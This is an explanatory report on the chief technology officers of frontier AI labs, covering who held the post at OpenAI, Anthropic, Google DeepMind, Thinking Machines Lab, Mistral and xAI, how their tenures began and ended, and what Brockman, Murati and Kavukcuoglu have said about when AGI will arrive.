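# Chief technology officers of frontier AI labs: tenures, AGI timelines and safety views

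## What a chief technology officer does at a frontier AI lab

A chief technology officer (CTO) is the executive responsible for a company's technology. A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Labs that have had a CTO include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; Elon Musk's xAI; the French company Mistral; and Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving the CTO post at OpenAI.

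People outside these companies listen to their CTOs mainly because a CTO presumably sees new models early and so might know something about where the technology is heading. How much a CTO knows depends on the job, which varies a lot. For example, a CTO may have watched each new model come out while running its training, or may have seen the power contracts while building data centres.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but speakers define it differently. According to heise's *All about global growth*, a report on changes in OpenAI's management, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied the arrival of AGI to profits of more than 100 billion dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a former CTO of the company, described it differently in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra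 and Alignment*, from September 2026. He said people at OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had turned out to be a "blurry thing". For him, the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. These two definitions could easily give different dates, since a company might earn its 100 billion from a system that learns nothing after training.

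An AGI timeline is a statement of when AGI will arrive. A complete one includes a definition of AGI, a date or range, and a degree of confidence. "AGI by 2030" includes only the date, so it is hard to judge later whether the speaker was right.

### The work behind the title

A chief technology officer at an AI lab may direct research and model training, run engineering and products, supply computing power, or do some mix of these.

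Directing research means choosing which experiments to run and which data and methods to use for the next model. It also means overseeing the training run, a process that uses a very large number of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work.

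Engineering and products means turning a trained model into something customers can rely on, and a surprising amount of that work has little to do with AI. In the same interview, Brockman recalled that the login system was one of the big bottlenecks when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Supplying computing power, or "compute", means obtaining chips, electricity and buildings and getting them to work together. Uday Ruddarraju leads this work at OpenAI. In a post quoted in *OpenAl elevates Uday Ruddaraju to CTO* (Kumar, 2026), he listed what there was to build, from distributed systems (software that spreads one job over many machines) to hardware, manufacturing and the civil engineering of data centres.

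Other executives share some of the CTO's responsibilities. A chief scientist or chief research officer sets or runs the research programme, and a CTO who works alongside one tends to have less say over research. A chief architect is a senior technical leader without general charge of engineering, though the duties of that title also vary. Anthropic created the role by dividing the CTO's post, while Google gave it to Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind as a promotion. The CTO of a parent company such as Meta or Microsoft is responsible for the technology of a whole conglomerate, in which training frontier models is one activity among many.

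### Twenty CTOs and one architect

The CTO role is loosely defined outside AI too. Before OpenAI, Brockman was CTO of the payments company Stripe, and in *#define CTO* he described trying to find out what that meant. He had joined as an engineer in 2010 and drifted into recruiting, writing cultural guides and holding one-to-one meetings with all the engineers. When the company made him CTO, the most common reaction was surprise that he wasn't CTO already. Stripe then hired a vice-president of engineering, Marc Hedlund, to manage what was then a group of 25 engineers. Brockman slowly realised that the role he had built for himself was almost entirely what a vice-president of engineering usually does, and that he had just handed it to Hedlund.

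Brockman asked about 20 CTOs and vice-presidents of engineering to describe their jobs. He expected every CTO to be the chief architect, the person who designs the company's systems, but found only one who was. Others saw themselves as facilitators who connected senior engineers with each other or mentored them, and one was in effect the head of product. Brockman eventually joined a team and went back to writing code, partly because he had lost touch with what was going on. He ended the essay without fully defining his own role.

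Twenty people whom one start-up executive could reach are a weak sample, but others in the industry have the same impression. *The CTO Show* (Graham-Cumming and Warner, 2023), a Cloudflare series in which one CTO interviews others, started from the premise that the role is widely misunderstood and differs enormously between companies. *From Founder to CTO*, on calv.info, describes types of CTO, including one who mostly deals with customers, such as Werner Vogels at Amazon's cloud business.

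Brockman suggested that the architect is so rare because an executive has to build on infrastructure extensively to judge it. A product can be judged part-time, since a good one is simple and its faults show quickly. If he is right, this matters more at an AI lab than it did at Stripe, because the systems that train a frontier model are among the most demanding kinds of infrastructure. It seems unwise to direct them in the hours left over from managing a large engineering department.

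### How Anthropic divided the post

Anthropic split the CTO's job between two people in October 2025. It hired Rahul Patil as CTO, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had been CTO, became chief architect. Anthropic listed the duties of each in its announcement.

| Area | What the work is | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The applications and developer tools through which customers use Claude | Patil |
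| Compute | Chips, and the capacity to run them | Patil |
| Infrastructure | The systems that keep large numbers of machines working reliably | Patil |
| Inference | Running a finished model to answer users' requests | Patil |
| Data science | Measuring how people use the products and how well the systems perform | Patil |
| Security | Keeping intruders away from company systems, customers' data and the models, which is partly a safety duty | Patil |
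| Large-scale model training | Running the enormous computing jobs that produce a new model | McCandlish (a deeper focus) |
| Pretraining | The first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data | McCandlish (kept) |
| Research productivity | Tools and practices that let researchers get through more experiments | McCandlish (new) |
| RL infrastructure | Systems for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes | McCandlish (new) |

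Both jobs include infrastructure. Patil is responsible for the systems that customers depend on, and McCandlish for those that researchers depend on. Training new models and serving existing ones both require chips, so McCandlish's work depends on computing capacity that Patil's department manages. Anthropic did not explain who decides when researchers and customers need the same machines, which could be the most important technical decision at a company short of chips.

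Anthropic described McCandlish as *continuing* to lead pretraining, so he must have led it while he was CTO. Anthropic's CTO was therefore someone who trained models until October 2025, and someone who ran the engineering organisation after that. Patil's career fits the second description: he held senior engineering posts at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle, then became CTO of Stripe, the job Brockman had once struggled to define. The reasons Anthropic gave were commercial. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and its president, Daniela Amodei, praised Patil's record of building infrastructure that businesses can depend on. All this comes from a press announcement, which is good evidence of how Anthropic first intended to divide the work but no evidence of how the two men divided it later.

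Anthropic split technical work and management much as Stripe had, but assigned the titles the other way round. At Stripe, Brockman, the early technical leader, remained CTO while a newcomer took over management under another title. Anthropic gave the CTO title to a newcomer, Patil, and a new title to McCandlish, the co-founder who stayed close to the technical work. McCandlish's role is therefore arguably more like Brockman's in 2014 than Patil's is, although Patil has the title Brockman held.

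### OpenAI without a CTO

OpenAI went further and left the post empty. In March 2025, some months after Murati left, heise reported that the company would not replace her and would instead give three other officers more responsibility. Only Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took on work that looks like a CTO's. He was to drive scientific progress and bring research and product development closer together. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, got day-to-day operations and global growth, and Julia Villagra, the chief people officer, got staffing. Some of the CTO's work also went to the chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted to spend more time leading research and product himself.

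OpenAI then brought the title back for parts of the business. Vijaye Raji became CTO of Applications, the products OpenAI builds on its models, in 2025. In a reorganisation in May 2026 he took charge of infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI reorganizes again this time with a single agentic vision*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* gives the same account, but both are thin digests and may well rest on the same original report. Raji did not run the core product, which went to Thibault Sottiaux. Nick Turley took charge of enterprise customers and Ashley Alexander of consumers.

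Srinivas Narayanan had an even narrower title, CTO of enterprise applications. He left OpenAI in April 2026. Parekh (2026) recounted in *AI* that the head of the company's Sora video product and its vice-president for science left the same month.

The third part of the job is compute. Kulkarni (2026), in *Uday Ruddarraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, quoted Ruddarraju's announcement of the new role in July 2026, a year after he arrived from xAI. Morris, in *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*, gave its scope as compute strategy and the infrastructure for developing and training frontier models. Kumar's headline called him simply "CTO", which is wrong and will probably confuse people for years. OpenAI added to the confusion in August, when it confirmed that it had a CTO for compute but declined to name the person, even though Ruddarraju had already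 announced the job on LinkedIn.

The compute job grew in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI*, reported that Ruddarraju would also take over infrastructure from Sachin Katti, who was staying on as an adviser. Katti's portfolio had included a 30-billion-dollar site in Georgia and an 8-gigawatt project in Ohio. Ruddarraju said he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side. Responsibility for hardware is still divided, and the company's chip chief, Richard Ho, took over a project that uses OpenAI's models for work such as designing chips.

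Job titles at OpenAI are a poor guide to who does what. In May 2026 at least four people there were in charge of something called infrastructure: Raji, Katti, Ruddarraju (then head of compute and infrastructure) and Brockman. Raji presumably ran the systems underneath the products and Katti the data centres, but an outsider cannot be confident where the boundaries were. The October change is the most recent to affect any of the partial titles. OpenAI does not appear to have named a company-wide CTO since Murati.

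### Whether Brockman does the job anyway

Brockman is the obvious candidate for an unofficial CTO. His duties expanded several times during 2026. He first oversaw OpenAI's products on an interim basis while Fidji Simo, the executive in charge, was on medical leave. In May the company made that official and gave him product strategy in addition to his work on AI infrastructure, according to Maxwell Zeff's Wired report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Simo's departure in July left him overseeing the ChatGPT business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

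Of the three things a lab's CTO might run, OpenAI's CTO appears to run products and infrastructure but not research. Chen was still the company's research chief at the end of September 2026, when Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review article about him.

But Brockman also does much that a CTO normally wouldn't, work that belongs to a chief operating officer or deputy chief executive. Parekh, drawing on an article in The Verge, wrote in August that Brockman had taken over the "scaling" arm, which covers nearly all of the commercial operation, and answered only to Altman. An anonymous source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described him as increasingly involved at every level of the company. He also phoned the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI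 Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

Accounts differ on how Brockman spends his time. The Information reported in an organisation chart of OpenAI, last updated in July 2026, that he spent most of it writing code. Two months later, he told Stratechery that he had stayed close to coding for almost a decade after his Stripe essay, but had since learned to move a team forward without being "hands on keyboard". He said his focus in 2026 was on building a leadership team. Brockman is better placed to know, and the line in the chart may be left over from an earlier version. Full-time programming would also be hard to combine with his work on products, infrastructure and the sales force.

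Brockman does much of a CTO's work and has the authority for it, but his job is much larger and someone else leads research. Calling him OpenAI's CTO in 2026 would misdescribe both him and the post. He now speaks about AGI and safety as a president who is also responsible for revenue, so these statements should be listed separately from those he made as CTO.

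## Who has held the post, and how each tenure began and ended

A tenure includes only the time a person holds the title of CTO. Mira Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 and announced her departure in 2024, but she became CTO on 5 May 2022, so her tenure was 29 months. Opinions count as a CTO's only if the person held the title when expressing them. This excludes anything Murati said about AGI in 2021, when she had another job, and anything Brockman has said since May 2022, as president.

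At least eight people across five labs have held the title. xAI appears never to have given it to anyone. Three of the eight tenures are ongoing, so their lengths, counted to 6 December 2026, are minimums.

| Lab | Holder | Start | End | Months | Previous post | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | December 2015 | May 2022 | 77 | CTO of Stripe | President of OpenAI |
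| OpenAI | Mira Murati | May 2022 | September 2024 | 29 | Head of research, product and partnerships at OpenAI | Chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab |
| Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | Unclear, probably by October 2024 | October 2025 | Probably 12 or more | Unclear (co-founder) | Chief architect of Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Rahul Patil | October 2025 | Running | 14 so far | CTO of Stripe | – |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Unclear, by December 2024 | August 2026 (probably) | 20 or more | Vice-president of research at Google DeepMind | Senior vice-president running Google DeepMind |
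| Thinking Machines Lab | Barret Zoph | By February 2025 | January 2026 | About 11 | Vice-president of research at OpenAI | A post at OpenAI under its head of products |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Soumith Chintala | January 2026 | Running (presumed) | 11 so far | Staff member at the lab, earlier at Meta | – |
| Mistral | Timothée Lacroix | Spring 2023 | Running (presumed) | About 43 so far | Researcher at Meta | – |

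### OpenAI

Brockman came from Stripe and was OpenAI's CTO from its founding in December 2015. He gave up the title to become president, a new role that combined company strategy with his own coding. *OpenAI leadership team update* (Altman, 2022) announced the change along with several other promotions. Brockman was training the company's flagship models at the time, and he remained more closely involved with the models than many CTOs are.

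Murati had been doing the work for 18 months before she got the title, leading research, product and partnerships. Altman credited her with bringing the three together for the release of DALL·E, the company's image generator. Her tenure would be 47 months long if it were counted from when she took on that work. The title is still the better measure because outsiders can usually date it, but it understates her time in the job.

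OpenAI in 2022 and Anthropic in 2025 changed CTOs in similar ways. At each company, a co-founder who trained models gave up the title but kept training models, and the new CTO had a large organisation to run. Murati's organisation at OpenAI included research, which Patil's at Anthropic does not.

In November 2023 Murati was briefly chief executive as well. OpenAI (2023) announced on the 17th that its board had removed Altman and appointed her in the interim, noting that she already led research, product and safety. Within three days the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and she went back to being CTO. Altman returned five days after his removal. *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024) is therefore not quite right in saying that she ran the company while he was gone. It seems sensible to treat her tenure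 as CTO as unbroken, and excluding those few days would not change its length in months.

She announced her resignation on 25 September 2024, saying that she wanted time for her own exploration. As Brice noted, she gave no leaving date and said only that she wanted a smooth transition. The 29 months therefore run to the announcement, and she may have stayed a little longer. Shortly afterwards, Altman announced that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, were also leaving. He said the three had decided independently.

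Altman also promised to say more soon about the transition. OpenAI does not appear to have appointed a successor in the two years since, though parts of the business have had their own CTOs.

### Anthropic

It is unclear when Sam McCandlish became CTO of Anthropic, or whether anyone held the title before him. The earliest dated evidence is from 2024, when Business Insider called him CTO and Responsible Scaling Officer, the person who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its models. This comes from *Draft:Sam McCandlish*, an unfinished Wikipedia article and a weak source. According to the draft, he handed the second role to his co-founder Jared Kaplan in October 2024, so he was presumably CTO by then. His tenure therefore probably lasted at least a year, and because Anthropic was founded in 2021, it lasted less than five.

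McCandlish's tenure as CTO ended in October 2025, when Anthropic hired Patil for the post and made McCandlish chief architect. McCandlish may not have lost much influence, because Anthropic's co-founders have power that a hired executive lacks. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A company made up entirely of the seven co-founders was to hold this stock. McCandlish is presumably one of the seven, whereas Patil joined more than four years after Anthropic was founded.

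Patil was still CTO when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that he was in charge of engineering and infrastructure, which matches the job Anthropic had announced 13 months earlier. Patil grew up in Bengaluru and studied computer science there, then earned a master's degree at Arizona State University and an MBA at the University of Washington.

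### Google DeepMind

Koray Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind for 13 years when he took over running it. He founded its deep learning team, which produced DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. Google's short biography of him lists his previous post as vice-president of research but gives no date for the change. He was signing Google's announcements as CTO by December 2024, when the company launched Gemini 2.0, so he held the title for at least 20 months.

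On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would become the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he did not inherit Hassabis's title. He is a senior vice-president who reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and he remains Google's chief AI architect. His responsibilities include Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

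It is unclear whether this ended his time as CTO. Hürriyet Daily News wrote that he "had served" in the post, while Nolan used the title as current. Google's biography also calls him CTO but may predate the change. Google does not seem to have named a successor. The post most likely lapsed, since Kavukcuoglu still oversees the technical work that a new CTO would take over. If Google considers him CTO as well as head of the lab, his tenure continues and has lasted at least 24 months.

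The handover was also gradual. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cited a Semafor report that Hassabis had spent a year passing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu. During that year Kavukcuoglu moved to Mountain View, Google's headquarters, and oversight of Gemini moved with him. Google presented the change as Hassabis's choice to spend more time on science. Constantin also reported a less flattering explanation and thought the two were not entirely consistent.

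Others' departures had left Kavukcuoglu with few rivals, which probably helped him win the promotion. Constantin described him as the only one of Gemini's co-leads still at Google. Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals were leaving to start their own company. The promotion came at a bad time for the lab. Nolan said Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June launch target.

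### Thinking Machines Lab

Zoph, whose exit from OpenAI became public the same day as Murati's, was the first CTO of her new company and already had the title when it introduced itself in February 2025. His tenure ended on 14 January 2026. Murati wrote on X that the company had parted ways with him and that Soumith Chintala would be the new CTO, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

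The reason is in dispute. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, set out the competing accounts:

- The technology publication Core Memory reported that Murati told staff the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct".
- Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, told her own staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Bloomberg reported her memo.

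In both accounts, Murati dismissed Zoph, but the reasons differ. Zoph and the two companies did not comment on the record to Kahn and Goldman.

Zoph returned to OpenAI with Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. Simo said the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Zoph was to report to her rather than to Mark Chen, the head of research, which suggests that OpenAI wanted him to work on products. Simo left in July 2026, so Zoph must have changed managers or jobs since then.

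The lab was losing other people too. Andrew Tulloch, also a co-founder, had gone to Meta late in 2025, and two more departures were reported the day after Zoph's. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the exits were mainly about money. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, but a young lab with that much still can't match the cash that OpenAI or Meta can offer many employees at once. Its shares are also a riskier form of pay. Any CTO of a young lab faces these pressures, whatever happened between Zoph and Murati.

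Chintala helped create PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks. He joined Thinking Machines in late 2025 after more than a decade at Meta, and had been there about two months when he was promoted to CTO. If he is still in the post, he has now been CTO for about as long as Zoph was.

### Mistral and xAI

Timothée Lacroix has been Mistral's CTO since he founded the company in spring 2023 with Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, and Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist. The figure of 43 months assumes he was still CTO in December 2026, which is likely but less certain than it is for Patil. That would make his by far the longest ongoing tenure.

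xAI is harder to describe, because there the question is whether the post ever existed. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) named the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering among the senior people who had left over the previous year. It mentioned no CTO, though a CTO who had stayed would not be on a list of departures. Other accounts of xAI's management also describe co-founders in charge of particular areas. Musk did take the title of CTO at X, the social network, in 2023, and X merged with xAI in March 2025. But that job concerned X's own product and software, and it does not make him CTO of the lab.

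Jimmy Ba probably came closest to being xAI's chief technology officer. He co-founded the company with 11 others in 2023 and oversaw research, safety and enterprise work, according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*. SatNews (2026) reported that he resigned in February 2026 after tensions in the technical team over demands for better models. Tony Wu, another co-founder, resigned the same week, and by then half of the founders had left.

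Musk had just folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in a deal that valued the two together at about 1.25 trillion dollars. He announced a reorganisation of the lab on 11 February. By the end of that month, two of the remaining co-founders, Guodong Zhang and Toby Pohlen, had taken on bigger roles, according to *SpaceX and xAI*, an organisation chart of more than 50 executives (Wayt, 2026).

SpaceX's own people then began to take jobs at xAI. In June Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, replaced the head of xAI's human data group. He manages hundreds of experts in subjects such as finance and science who help teach Grok, xAI's chatbot. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) called the group the team responsible for training Grok. The role is important but much narrower than a CTO's, since he doesn't run xAI's research or its computing.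 Musk presumably has final authority over the technology.

### Routes in and out

Brockman, McCandlish, Zoph and Lacroix, half of the eight holders, were co-founders. Murati and Kavukcuoglu worked their way up at companies others had founded. Patil is the only one an established lab hired from outside directly into the post, though Chintala comes close.

None of the three people known to have succeeded another CTO was a founder. This fits the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which by then needed someone to run a large organisation more than they needed another founder as CTO. Chintala was appointed at a small lab, so the simpler explanation there is that the co-founders were leaving.

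Five people have given up the title, if Kavukcuoglu is one of them. Three stayed at their companies. Kavukcuoglu was promoted, McCandlish changed roles, and Brockman's move was somewhere between the two, since he became president but kept coding. Murati and Zoph left, and both were soon working for a competitor of their old lab.

Three of the five had successors. OpenAI left the post empty after Murati, and Google seems to have done the same after Kavukcuoglu. The post is probably less essential to them than that of finance chief, which neither company would be likely to leave empty for two years.

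### Why an average would mislead

The figures do not support a typical tenure for CTOs at frontier labs because some tenures are still ongoing. Brockman's lasted 77 months, while Patil's has lasted 14 so far. The average of the two, 45.5 months, is far from either figure and will rise to 51.5 if Patil stays for another year.

Leaving Patil out because his tenure is still running reduces the "average" to Brockman's 77 months. It also biases the average toward short tenures, because a recently appointed CTO is counted only if they have already left.

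Using all eight people would reduce the problem but not remove it. Three are apparently still in post, and the start dates for McCandlish and Kavukcuoglu are unclear. That leaves Brockman, Murati and Zoph, whose tenures lasted 77, 29 and about 11 months.

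## When they expect AGI, and what each forecast means

Of the eight people who have been CTO of a frontier lab, Greg Brockman has the fullest record of AGI forecasts, though he made most of them after giving up the title. Mira Murati made one forecast precise enough to check. Koray Kavukcuoglu talks about AGI but does not appear to have put a date on it. The other five are much less prominent as forecasters, though they may still have opinions.

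### Brockman as CTO

Brockman's earliest known forecast dates from 2017 and is known only from the memory of John Collison, a Stripe co-founder and former colleague. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Collison reminded him that he had once put AGI "two or three years" away. Brockman asked whether he had really said that and pointed out that there was no recording. An eight-year-old recollection is weak evidence, but it fits the mood at OpenAI at the time. Brockman recalled a board member telling him in 2018 that everyone was excited about near-term AGI.

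That board member doubted that AGI was close, arguing that if it were, AI would already be producing enormous economic value. Brockman told Collison that this was a fair criticism in 2018. Brockman gave a talk that year called *Can We Rule Out Near-Term AGI?*, and his answer was no. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast of AGI in two or three years, since someone who gave near-term AGI a 5% chance could also say it can't be ruled out.

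OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody had built such a system by 2020, so the 2017 forecast was wrong if Brockman made it and had a similar definition in mind. Collison was more generous, saying "we didn't get AGI, but we didn't not get AGI either".

Brockman's own standard for AGI seems to have risen since then. In April 2026 he said that if someone had shown him the current systems five years earlier, when he was still CTO, he would have recognised them as what OpenAI had been talking about. By the standard he remembers having as CTO, AGI had arrived by April 2026, but as president he required more.

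### A forecast that was too cautious

The conversation with Collison probably took place in mid-2025, because Collison spoke of ChatGPT's interface as two and a half years old. Brockman, by then president, described five levels of AGI that OpenAI used: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. He placed the technology "somewhere in level three". Nothing suggests that the levels are equally far apart, so this does not mean the technology was 60% of the way to AGI.

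He also explained why he distrusted dates. When OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, he listed the dates by which it should beat particular players. The system missed the first one. He concluded that a team can schedule its experiments but not their results, which is a good argument against naming a year for AGI.

Brockman did give Collison one forecast with a date. He said AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in two to five years, which meant mid-2027 at the earliest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came with the help of AI in November 2026, about a year and a half after he spoke. His forecast was too pessimistic, although he may have been far too optimistic about AGI in 2017. A single hit or miss is little evidence of his judgement, but this one is a reason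 not to assume that the dates executives predict are always too early.

### What "70–80% there" means

Brockman's best-known forecast comes from *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Alex Kantrowitz published by early April 2026. Kantrowitz asked whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AGI already existed. Brockman said people could debate it, and that deciding where to draw the line was more a "vibe" than science. By his own definition, he said, he was "basically like 70-80% there".

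He then gave all three parts of a complete AGI timeline, which is rare:

- **Definition:** a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Its abilities would still be "jagged", meaning far above human level at some tasks and much weaker at others.
- **Date:** "within the next couple of years", so by about April 2028.
- **Confidence:** "extremely clear".

The 70–80% is a share of progress. It is easy to misread as a probability, as though Brockman thought AGI had a 70–80% chance of arriving, but he was close to certain that it would arrive. A share of progress also gives no date until someone assumes a speed. If *p* is the percentage already done and *r* is the number of percentage points gained each year, the time left is (100 − *p*) / *r* years. The results vary a lot:

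| Assumed progress per year | Arrival if 70% done in April 2026 | Arrival if 80% done in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | April 2032 | April 2030 |
| 10 points | April 2029 | April 2028 |
| 20 points | October 2027 | April 2027 |

If OpenAI started from zero when it was founded in December 2015, it has averaged about seven or eight points a year. At that pace, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. Brockman's "couple of years" requires 10 to 15 points a year, so he must expect progress to speed up.

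He said he expected this because AI was in an early phase of "takeoff", in which developers use AI to build better AI and so work faster. He also said that with the models released around December 2025, the share of a user's tasks that AI did had risen from about 20% to about 80%. If anything like that happened again, the remaining progress would take months.

But there is also good reason to expect a slowdown. Brockman's definition depends on the "floor", the tasks AI does worst, and he admitted that AI still struggled with some very basic ones. A system can reach 80% by mastering whatever is easy to train. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks with measurable results, such as mathematics and programming, but that a poem is much harder to grade. If the last 20% consists mostly of work that is hard to grade, it could take longer than the first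 80%. He thought grading was becoming less of an obstacle, partly because AI can help to grade open-ended work.

### From "almost there" to the "AGI era"

Five months later Brockman told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now". His forecast is hard to get wrong because it allows for three models. He said the technology would cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, with Astra (which OpenAI was about to announce), or with the one after it.

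If this statement and the one from April used the same scale, OpenAI covered the last 20 to 30 points in roughly five months, a rate of 50 to 70 points a year. A change of definition probably explains part of the jump. He used his own definition in April but was guessing at everyone else's in September. He also described AGI in September in terms of learning from and adapting to users, rather than the tasks he had talked about in April.

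Some of it seems to be real progress, though. Brockman said that with Astra, computer use had "really crossed the threshold for me". Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Earlier models mostly needed a purpose-built connection to each program and couldn't use software without one. Since his April definition was about what AI can do on a computer, better computer use removed one of the main obstacles to meeting it.

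### "Line of sight" and "no recipe"

In the April interview Brockman also said that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI through its text-based models, a claim about the route that gives no date. He said the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI." He was defending a decision to stop work on the Sora video product and concentrate computing power on the GPT models.

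Many researchers disagree with Brockman, as The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* pointed out. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models don't understand the physical world, have no permanent memory and cannot plan properly. François Chollet defines intelligence as learning new skills efficiently and rates language models very low on that. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind agrees with Brockman. He compares predicting the next word to evolution, a simple rule that produces great complexity at a large enough scale.

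Brockman has a partial answer on memory. He told Stratechery that letting a model write notes to itself had worked far better than anyone would have expected, and that it doesn't matter whether memories are stored in those notes or in the model's internal numbers. This seems right about usefulness, but it is a less persuasive reply to Chollet, because a model with good notes may still be slow to learn a new skill. Brockman conceded to Kantrowitz that OpenAI might be missing something by neglecting other approaches, but said it had to make a bet.

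Kavukcuoglu sounded much less sure of how to reach AGI. Around the end of 2025, as Google DeepMind's CTO, he told Melissa Heikkilä in a Financial Times interview that "we do not have… the recipe of how to build AGI", because it was still research (*An interview with Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on his new role*, quoted in telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*). The interview followed the November 2025 release of Gemini 3, the model he was discussing, which had impressed rivals enough for OpenAI to declare a "code red", according to OODA Loop's *Google’s Koray Kavukcuoglu*.

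The two positions are closer than the slogans sound. Brockman also said that getting to AGI would take "further science and research", so he wasn't claiming to have a finished recipe. The positions differ on how surprising that research is likely to be. Brockman expected to reach AGI by improving a kind of model OpenAI already had. The "no recipe" position allows that something essential may be missing, and anyone who believes that should be reluctant to name a year.

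### Whether Kavukcuoglu has given a date

Kavukcuoglu does not appear to have given a date for AGI, either as CTO or since he took over Google DeepMind in August 2026. He appeared on Google's podcast the following month. Google's *Be in the know of what’s next* advertised the episode as reflections on his career and on "what it means to build AGI at Google", and did not mention a forecast.

If Koray Kavukcuoglu has named a date for AGI, he most likely did so in an on-stage interview with Jessica Lessin in about October, *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. They discussed when autonomous systems would arrive, but a system can be autonomous without being AGI. For example, a program that runs unsupervised for a week and only fixes software would be autonomous but would fail almost every definition of AGI.

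At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that reaching AGI first was the company's constant goal. *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of that interview, reported no date for AGI. Kavukcuoglu credited DeepMind's recent progress partly to "self-improvement", in which AI systems help to develop themselves. Brockman calls the same mechanism takeoff, so Kavukcuoglu now has a reason to expect AGI sooner than he did a year earlier. He also said he was 100% certain that his lab would set the standard at the frontier, but this expresses confidence about beating Anthropic and OpenAI, not about AGI.

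Kavukcuoglu's forecast also can't be inferred from his colleagues' views. Demis Hassabis, then his chief executive, expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In September 2026 the lab's DeepMind Institute introduced itself, under the words "As we near AGI", with an essay by Shane Legg, James Manyika and Hassabis, which Kavukcuoglu did not co-write.

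### Murati's PhD-level forecast

In April 2023, when she was OpenAI's CTO, Murati told the Associated Press that by AGI she meant highly autonomous systems that can produce significant economic output and work across different domains. She said OpenAI was far from having a safe, reliable and aligned AGI. Her remark is weaker evidence about timing than it seems, because a lab could build an AGI well before it could build a safe, reliable and aligned one.

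She gave a more useful forecast in June 2024, while still CTO, in a conversation at Dartmouth. She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and said OpenAI expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within the next couple of years. When her interviewer asked whether she meant in a year, she suggested a year and a half, which would be December 2025.

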